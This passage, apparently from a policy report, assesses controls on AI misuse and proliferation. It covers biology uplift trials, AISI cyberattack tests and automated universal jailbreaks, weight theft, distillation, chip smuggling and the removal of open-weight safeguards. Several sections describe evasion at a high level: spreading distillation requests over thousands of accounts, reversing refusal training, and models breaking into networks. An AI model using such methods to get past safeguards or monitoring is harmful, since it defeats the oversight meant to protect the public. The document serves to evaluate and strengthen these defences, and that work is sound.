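OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to the kind of precondition discussed here, because it applies before anyone decides to release the model. But like most of the proposed limits, these rules depend on vague terms, in this case "significant" and "sufficient", which the companies interpret first.

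### How much do models help with biology?

The best way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how they do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly dividing 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. One group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers.

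Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), though chance could explain the difference. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages of the procedures. The researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

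The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices with only the internet. Overall, accuracy was about three and a half times as high with AI. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

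Models were far better at answering questions about biology than at helping novices do the physical work. METR (2026) points out that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An assessor who relied on question-and-answer tests would have badly overestimated what a novice could do with such a model.

However, the laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline suggests. With so few people finishing, it could easily have missed a large effect. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 5 to 10 percent. The models it tested are also well over a year old, and the participants were novices. A trained biologist might need help with only one step, and might benefit much more from a model that is good at answering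 questions.

A small trial in November 2026 shows how hard it is to keep measuring misuse risk as new models appear. The developers of Beam, a new model, gave participants five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, some with Beam and some with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that nine of ten people with Beam and eight of ten with Kimi scored zero. The report acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant. The Beam group's one non-zero score in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

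The comparison with Kimi is also a doubtful guide to safety. If each new model only has to be about as dangerous as the last one, many small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any developer failing the test. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem because the baseline is fixed. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline for new weapons, a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

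### Hacking without help

A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, without the laboratory work that would slow an attacker down. The strongest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

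AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. This network has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both of these OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

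| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had no security team watching it and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Real companies may be harder to attack because they may have security teams watching. Many will be easier, because Zero Energy follows much of the standard advice on cyber defence and plenty of companies do not.

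The test measures what the models can do, not how well OpenAI controls them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the testers disabled the cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. A test of control would run the public versions on the same network, have skilled testers try to get past the safeguards, and count how many runs still succeeded.

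The result does change the threat model, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards no longer needs hacking skills or much money. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had warned that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at its launch in November, and AISI thinks its results support the rating for both models. The public can use a model with that rating, so its safety depends on the safeguards.

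Developers also cannot easily avoid the problem by not teaching models to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyberattack ability increasingly comes as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If so, relaxing a limit on general capability will also make models better at hacking, and safeguards will have to improve along with them.

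### Testing safeguards and building a safety case

AISI also attacks the safeguards themselves. In February 2026 it published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for a wide range of harmful requests, against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a real example of the shared weakness in the calculation above, and it is worse in one respect, because its discoverer can pass it on to people who could never have found it. AISI tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's security through voluntary collaborations. A precondition would have to make such tests compulsory, or a company could stop cooperating when it expected a bad result.

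This evidence can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. AISI has published a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and an example of a case that relies on safeguards against misuse. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that Astra is not capable enough at hacking to be dangerous. The argument that models could not give novices dangerous help in biology had some support in mid-2025, but Anthropic now treats Mythos 5 as able to help novices with known weapons.

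A case that relies on safeguards has to start with a precise claim, for instance that putting a model on sale will not raise the yearly chance of a particular kind of attack by more than a stated amount. It lists the ways an attacker could reach the model. For each of them it needs an estimate of how likely the attacker is to get past the safeguards, and of how much the model would then help. A rough version of the sum is

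added attacks ≈ attackers × chance of getting past the safeguards × increase in chance of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model and 2.6 percent of them get past its safeguards. If the model raises each of those people's chance of success by 1 percentage point, it adds about one successful attack every four years. If it raises the chance by 90 points, it adds about 23 a year. The same safeguards might be tolerable for a model that helps novices only slightly in the laboratory, but far too weak for one that can break into networks unaided. If an attack could cause a pandemic, even one every four years would be far too many.

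Each new jailbreak can make these estimates out of date. Anthropic's February risk report has roughly this structure, with sections on the threat, the models' capabilities, the protections and the overall risk. It also covers how available universal jailbreaks are and how quickly the company can fix them. But it left the contractors' platforms out of its list of ways to reach a model. Even excellent estimates for the public product would have missed 50,000 people whom the filters did not cover. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low, and now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this sort it doesn't know about.

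### A test for strong control

An official deciding whether misuse controls are strong enough to relax a limit could ask for all of the following:

1. The threat model names the attacker's skill, money and time, the harm, and a baseline with a fixed date. The developer cannot change any of these once it has seen how its model performs.
2. Uplift trials, with safeguards on and off, are large enough to rule out a stated increase in success, such as a doubling. They include trained people as well as novices.
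3. Outside testers with at least the named attacker's resources try to find a universal jailbreak and fail.
4. The testers attack all the layers together. They publish the share of attempts, and the share of persistent attackers, that get past everything.
5. Filters and logs work on every route to the model, including those for contractors and employees. Inspectors check by sending harmless test requests that ought to set off an alarm.
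6. The company detects a staged attack spread over several accounts and stops it before it would have succeeded. For hacking, this now means within about five hours.
7. DNA suppliers catch test orders for dangerous sequences, including disguised ones.
8. The company publishes how many legitimate requests its filters block as well as how many dangerous ones they miss, so that it can't loosen them unnoticed.
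9. The testers repeat the work for each new model, and whenever someone finds a jailbreak that gets through.

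## What would count as strong control of proliferation?

Those tests only cover attackers who have to go through the company that made the model, not those who have their own copy of the weights or a model just as good. Scher and colleagues list "strong misuse and proliferation controls" among the conditions that might end the halt they propose, but they don't define "strong". Apart from open release, capability can spread in four ways. Someone can steal the weights, take the training methods, distil the model through a paid account, or build a comparable one with bought or smuggled chips.

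### Theft of the weights

The usual measure of weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by RAND, an American research organisation. The report defines five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers looking for an opportunity |
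| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The ordinary operations of leading state services |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable state services |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the release of Claude Mythos, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, a capable state intelligence service that badly wanted a model's weights could probably get them.

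The companies' own policies support the same conclusion. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The policy behind them covered criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but the only state attacks it covered were broad, untargeted ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that the company now requires protection against insiders. For the whole industry, it recommends SL4 and protection against every insider up to the chief executive. But a policy doesn't verify a company's security, so outsiders mostly have to guess what level it has reached.

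The levels also depend on what attackers can do, which is changing. A developer at SL3 can stop a crime syndicate that relies on its own hackers, but may not stop one that has bypassed the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and can use the model to break into networks. A precondition that cites a RAND level should therefore specify that the attackers have the best AI models available at the time of the test.

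The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims to reach SL5, meaning protection against top state services, by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan those furthest ahead. The standard describes even SL5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. If relaxing a limit on AI development required SL5, the limit would probably last until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

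The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which predates Mythos and Astra, argued that SL3 was appropriate for the models of its time because the main worry was that criminals would steal the weights and publish them. It said that assuring safety would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company should not attempt SL5 alone.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want companies to protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not to attempt security against a rival superpower. They consider that level of security implausible. It could take years of extreme focus and would drive away foreign researchers, and at most American AI companies more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. They also fear that sealing a project against spies would make an attack more likely.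 In their wider strategy, rival superpowers restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks likely to give one of them lasting dominance, which works best if each side can see what the other is doing.

They argue that a public leak may be far worse than theft by a rival state, since terrorists are much more likely than governments to build a biological weapon. That is a good reason to deal with criminals and insiders first. But a state that stole the weights would also have to guard them, and its security might be no better than SL3. A precondition could require less than SL5 if its only purpose were to keep weights from terrorists, but not if it were meant to preserve a lead over China.

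Weight security is hard to assess because a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so a year without a known theft might mean only that nobody noticed one. A better test is to hire a team with the resources of the chosen level, give it an ordinary employee's login, and ask it to remove a dummy file as large as the real weights. The file's size helps the defenders. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, so if a data centre let out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them over the network.

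### Leaks of training methods

A competitor who learns how a company trains its models doesn't need the weights. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it about sevenfold. For a developer with 10,000 chips, learning of such an invention would help training as much as adding 60,000 more.

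Limits on outgoing data do little to protect research ideas, because a researcher can carry them in their head. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how officials in an adversarial country could refuse to let a visiting employee leave until the employee reveals confidential ideas. They propose that companies give each employee access only to what their job requires, and that governments help vet staff and share intelligence about spies.

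Under the MIRI draft agreement, an international body would divide research that advances general AI capability into work that governments monitor and work that they ban. Inspectors would interview researchers, follow where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so governments might be able to keep track of them. They cite as a precedent the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. The Supreme Court has not settled whether that law violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a publication before the Court could rule.

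Secrecy also conflicts with some of the proposed limits. The AI Futures Project would have companies publish nearly all their safety research, and some of that research might help competitors build more capable models.

This is the hardest of the four routes to measure. When a competitor suddenly needs much less computation to get the same results, it may have stolen an idea or found it independently. An assessor could plant plausible but false results in a company's restricted files and watch for anyone outside who acts on them. That would catch some thieves, but not a former employee who uses real results from memory.

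### Distillation

Through distillation, a developer can copy some of a rival model's abilities without breaking into the rival's systems. The developer opens accounts with the rival, sends the model large numbers of questions, and trains a new model on the answers. The developer then decides what the new model will refuse.

Misuse filters do little to prevent this, because the questions can be about ordinary mathematics and programming. If AISI is right that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming skill, harmless-looking answers could still help produce a dangerous model.

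A company can check who its customers are, limit how much they use, show them only a model's answers and not its reasoning, and look for accounts that behave alike. A distiller who wanted 10 million answers in a month would stand out at once if it sent about 330,000 requests a day from one account, but it could spread them over 10,000 accounts that each sent about 33 a day, roughly what a busy office worker might send. The company would then have to notice what the accounts had in common, such as payment details, internet addresses or the style of the questions. A distiller who bought access through resellers could hide much of that.

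Even good detection reveals only the requests, not how the answers were used. A company that accuses a rival of distillation may be able to show that suspicious accounts collected a lot of text, but without the rival's training data it can't show that the text went into a model. Similarity between the two models' writing is also weak evidence, because the rival can attribute it to the large amount of AI-written text on the public web.

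For the same reasons, a company that has caught nobody can't conclude that its controls work. It could instead pay outside testers to distil its model on a fixed budget, and measure how much the testers' model had improved by the time the company closed their accounts. A distiller needs a decent model to start from and chips to train and run it, so controls on chips also make distillation harder.

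### Export controls and smuggling

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required exporters to get a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. Officials can refuse the licence or punish a seller who ships without one.

The rules have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the department restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July the government lifted the restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that in December 2025 the government announced that companies could also sell China the more powerful H200. A precondition that required only that export controls be in force would have been met throughout, regardless of which chips the rules allowed companies to sell.

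Many chips also reach China illegally. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about 25 percent of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A separate estimate, based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much they sell, gave a similar result.

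The interval is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that investigators detect is a guess. Epoch AI says the evidence can't settle whether that share is closer to 10 percent or 80 percent. Even the low end of the interval is a lot of computing power.

Trade records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in matching exports.

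The largest criminal case involves the American server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 police arrested its co-founder and two colleagues for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. BISI reports that they are accused of using fake documents and dummy equipment to get through audits, which would mean that auditors counted the equipment on site and still found nothing wrong.

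On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to follow, saying the chips had leaked from "our customers' customers' customer". He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted chips. If both statements are true, a seller can comply fully with the law and still not know where its chips end up.

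Huang also described Nvidia's attempt to check on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its hardware. The chips often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them, and Megaspeed stopped Nvidia's staff from opening some of the boxes. Nvidia then refused to sell it any more. Press reports cited by Epoch AI say that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips and that Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Some of the other 50,000 may have been in boxes. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

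He also admitted that he had not told Nvidia's board about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Even without that, Nvidia would be a poor choice as the only inspector of its customers, because it earns money from every sale.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, one of the three chip bills that Amodei supports, would require a way of verifying the location of exported chips. In the strictest option, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server there. Smugglers can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but they can't make it seem closer. Hendrycks and colleagues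 expect several servers together to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to identify the country in most cases.

The method fails if smugglers extract the secret code that identifies the chip and leave another device in Singapore to reply in its place. It also can't locate an unpowered chip in a box, so officials would have to treat a chip as missing if it had not replied for some time.

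The industry's public and private statements differ on whether chip tracking is practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him they could meet them, though they never put that in writing.

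The bill may not require location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" audits instead, and would give it up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, since otherwise a smuggler can hide the evidence first. This seems right, especially after the Supermicro case. Random checks can also be small. If 1 percent of a customer's chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one missing chip. The inspector must be able to choose which boxes to open, and must test the chips to rule out dummies.

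*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, the committee's chairman, signalled support on the day of the hearing for adding chip bills to the annual defence bill. But a chip can help a Chinese developer without leaving its authorised location. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's complaint that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Epoch AI notes that this remote use is generally legal and excludes it from its smuggling estimate. Stopping it would require cloud companies to check who rents their chips and what they train.

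### The MIRI register

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is the most complete design for controlling chips. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site that inspectors could visit. A register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a working chip as broken and sell it.

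Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell chips to each other fairly freely, but would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else.

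The size of the unregistered clusters follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which a training run needs approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for an outright ban. Anyone training above the lower threshold would have to submit their code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP.

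The smuggling estimates show how demanding this design is. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled. If someone gathered 1 percent of them in one place, those 6,600 could carry out a banned 10²⁴ FLOP run in less than two days, on the same assumptions under which sixteen would take two years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster of 6,600 might therefore escape notice.

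Tracking new chips will cover most of the world's computing power fairly quickly, because the amount companies add is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. But the danger depends on how many chips remain hidden, not on their share of the total, so Scher and colleagues insist on finding the old ones as well.

For suspected secret sites, they propose challenge inspections, which would require a country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consent of every member of an executive council that starts with only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspections would therefore be weakest against the two countries most able to cheat, though each could still use spies and satellites to watch the other, and a veto would itself look suspicious.

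### Two different aims

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses many of the same tools for a narrower purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and leave the superpowers to deter each other.

| | MIRI draft agreement | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Everyone, including the United States and China | Terrorists and small pariah states |
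| Chip records | A register of all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A licence for each sale of high-end chips, with notice of resale or relocation |
| Checks | Inspectors at declared sites; challenge inspections | Visits by enforcement officers, tamper-evident cameras, location checks |
| Training | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | No cap, but rivals may sabotage a threatening project |
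| Information | Bans on some research | Protection of weights and ideas; no public release of expert-level virology models |

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that chips could be designed to work only with a regularly renewed licence, or to connect only to an approved list of other chips. Restricting connections would make it harder to assemble small stolen batches into a large cluster. They expect such measures to be imperfect but to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

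They are more optimistic than Scher and colleagues about finding secret data centres, which they say satellites can easily detect. That is probably true of the giant sites needed to match the frontier, but a terrorist group with stolen weights would need far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it. Weight security therefore matters more for their purpose than the chip register does. But a competent state with a few thousand missing chips could defeat the agreement MIRI proposes.

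### What an assessor could check

A single developer can meet the first four of these tests:

1. Outside attackers with the resources of the chosen RAND level, the best available AI models and an employee's login fail to remove dummy weights from any place where the company keeps real ones.
2. No one person, including the chief executive, can copy the weights alone.
3. Staff can open only the research files their work requires, and false results planted in those files do not turn up outside.
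4. Testers with a fixed budget and many accounts fail to distil more than a stated amount of capability before the company stops them.

The others need governments, because a company cannot inspect its rivals or its customers' customers:

5. Every developer with a comparable model passes the first four tests, since a thief will choose the weakest.
6. The number of chips that factories have made, minus those that inspectors have seen destroyed, matches the register. Inspectors choose at random which serial numbers to see and which boxes to open.
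7. When officials secretly move test chips across a border, the location system reports them missing within a stated time, even if the chips stay switched off.
8. Cloud companies identify who is renting large numbers of chips, and catch testers who use front companies.
9. Independent estimates of smuggled computing power agree reasonably well, and even their upper end is too small to train the models that the precondition is meant to contain.
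10. Inspectors can reach a suspected site within a day, and the country they want to inspect has no veto.

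## How long can controls hold once models are openly released or cheap to rebuild?

Those controls depend on developers wanting to keep their models to themselves, and many don't. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and American ones including Amazon, publish the weights of powerful models for anyone to download, so no one needs to steal them.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline for several weeks in 2026 because nobody outside the company had a copy. If it had published the weights, every downloaded copy would have kept working. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes weights gives up the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

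Most of the safeguards in a hosted service run on the company's servers, not in the weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai described three protections when it announced the model in August 2026: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training changes the weights, so people who download the model run it without the screening and monitoring unless they add their own. UK AISI warns that users can often reverse refusal training easily.

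The weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by late September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards but failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but UK AISI similarly found that the safeguards on earlier open models barely hindered its testers.

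Safeguards in the weights can also fail by accident. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

### Protections inside the weights

One way to protect a published model is to keep it from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and their resistance was more than ten times better than that of models protected after training.

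However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. They were also less than a hundredth the size of today's leading open models, and a much larger model might work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on pathogens and still have a useful model. If hacking ability comes largely from programming skill, as AISI believes, a developer would have to remove much of the programming skill that customers want.

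In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried a different design. During training, they confined knowledge of a chosen subject to its own set of parameters, which they could then delete. When they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an earlier method that tries to make a finished model forget. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, mentions recent work by the company and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as possibly promising.

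*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, presented in 2025) showed that tests can easily make these protections look more durable than they are. An attacker also has far more time than the testers. Nobody can ban someone who has a copy of the weights, so even a 0.6 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 99.8 percent chance of at least one success over 1,000 independent attempts. An assessor should therefore probably assume that a published model has no safeguards, unless outside testers with a large budget have tried and failed to defeat them.

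### How far behind are open models?

How long controls can hold matters for limits on AI development because the best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. It would not matter much if the gap were ten years.

On 3 December, Raschka (2026) published the most recent measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best open-weight model on an index that combines many tests was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first publicly available closed model to reach its score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days before the measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

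Other general measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. In an analysis published in May, Epoch AI found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) placed DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

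UK AISI measured the best open model of June 2026 as 4 to 7 months behind the frontier at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. Some open models are much weaker at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models, but an attacker can pick the best open model available.

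If a gap of 4 to 7 months persists, an open-weight model that can do what GPT-6.2 Astra did to the Zero Energy network will appear between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and UK AISI cautioned in the summer that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. But in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete cyberattack tools on its own.

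### Using the gap

Staged release is a way to use those months. The developer first gives a model to a few trusted people, then widens access as it learns more about the risks or as defenders finish preparing. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which let vetted defenders use the model before anyone else. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Brockman calls such a period a "defenders window". *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) applies the phrase to lawmakers as well.

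Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet shipped to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can therefore lose part of their head start in the last few days, when attackers can use the published fix to locate the vulnerability.

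A company can reverse every stage of a release except publishing the weights, so the evidence of safety should be strongest at that stage. The Centre for Future Generations similarly proposes a tiered system in which developers may release a model more openly only as they demonstrate that it is safe.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights and cited safety as a reason. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly done this before. Such a delay gives defenders time, but it does little to make the published model safer unless the developer also changes the weights. The developer also loses control of the timing if a competitor publishes an equivalent model first.

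### The July 2026 letters

In July 2026 there were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged officials not to restrict open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

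The signatories argue that open models let small companies and public institutions use advanced AI cheaply, without depending on one supplier. They concede that developers can't control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that the maker of a closed one might miss or hide. They add that criminals can also misuse or steal closed models, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

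Supporters of open release have at least one good example. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

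Anthropic did not sign, and three days later Amodei published a reply. He denied ever wanting to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. He wants governments to stop selling China powerful chips, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global, so China would have to agree to them.

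Amodei also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years. This is a good objection to the analogy with open-source software, where defenders can often publish a fix soon after learning of a flaw.

Both sides have money at stake. The Next Web quotes a critic who thinks Anthropic's reluctance reflects its business strategy, since open models compete with the ones it sells. But Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them.

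Neither side wants a general ban. The hard question is what should happen when a model fails its safety test. The maker of a closed model can add filters, restrict access and try again, but the maker of an open model has only the protections inside the weights. A rule that treats both kinds equally may therefore forbid publishing the most capable open models in practice. Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, wants mandatory rules for frontier models but doesn't want them to become "open-weights policy by another name". He points out that most open models compete on cost and convenience, not at the frontier. A rule based on capability could leave those models alone, but it would have to cover a model like GLM-5.3 to help prevent misuse.

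### What the House chairmen found

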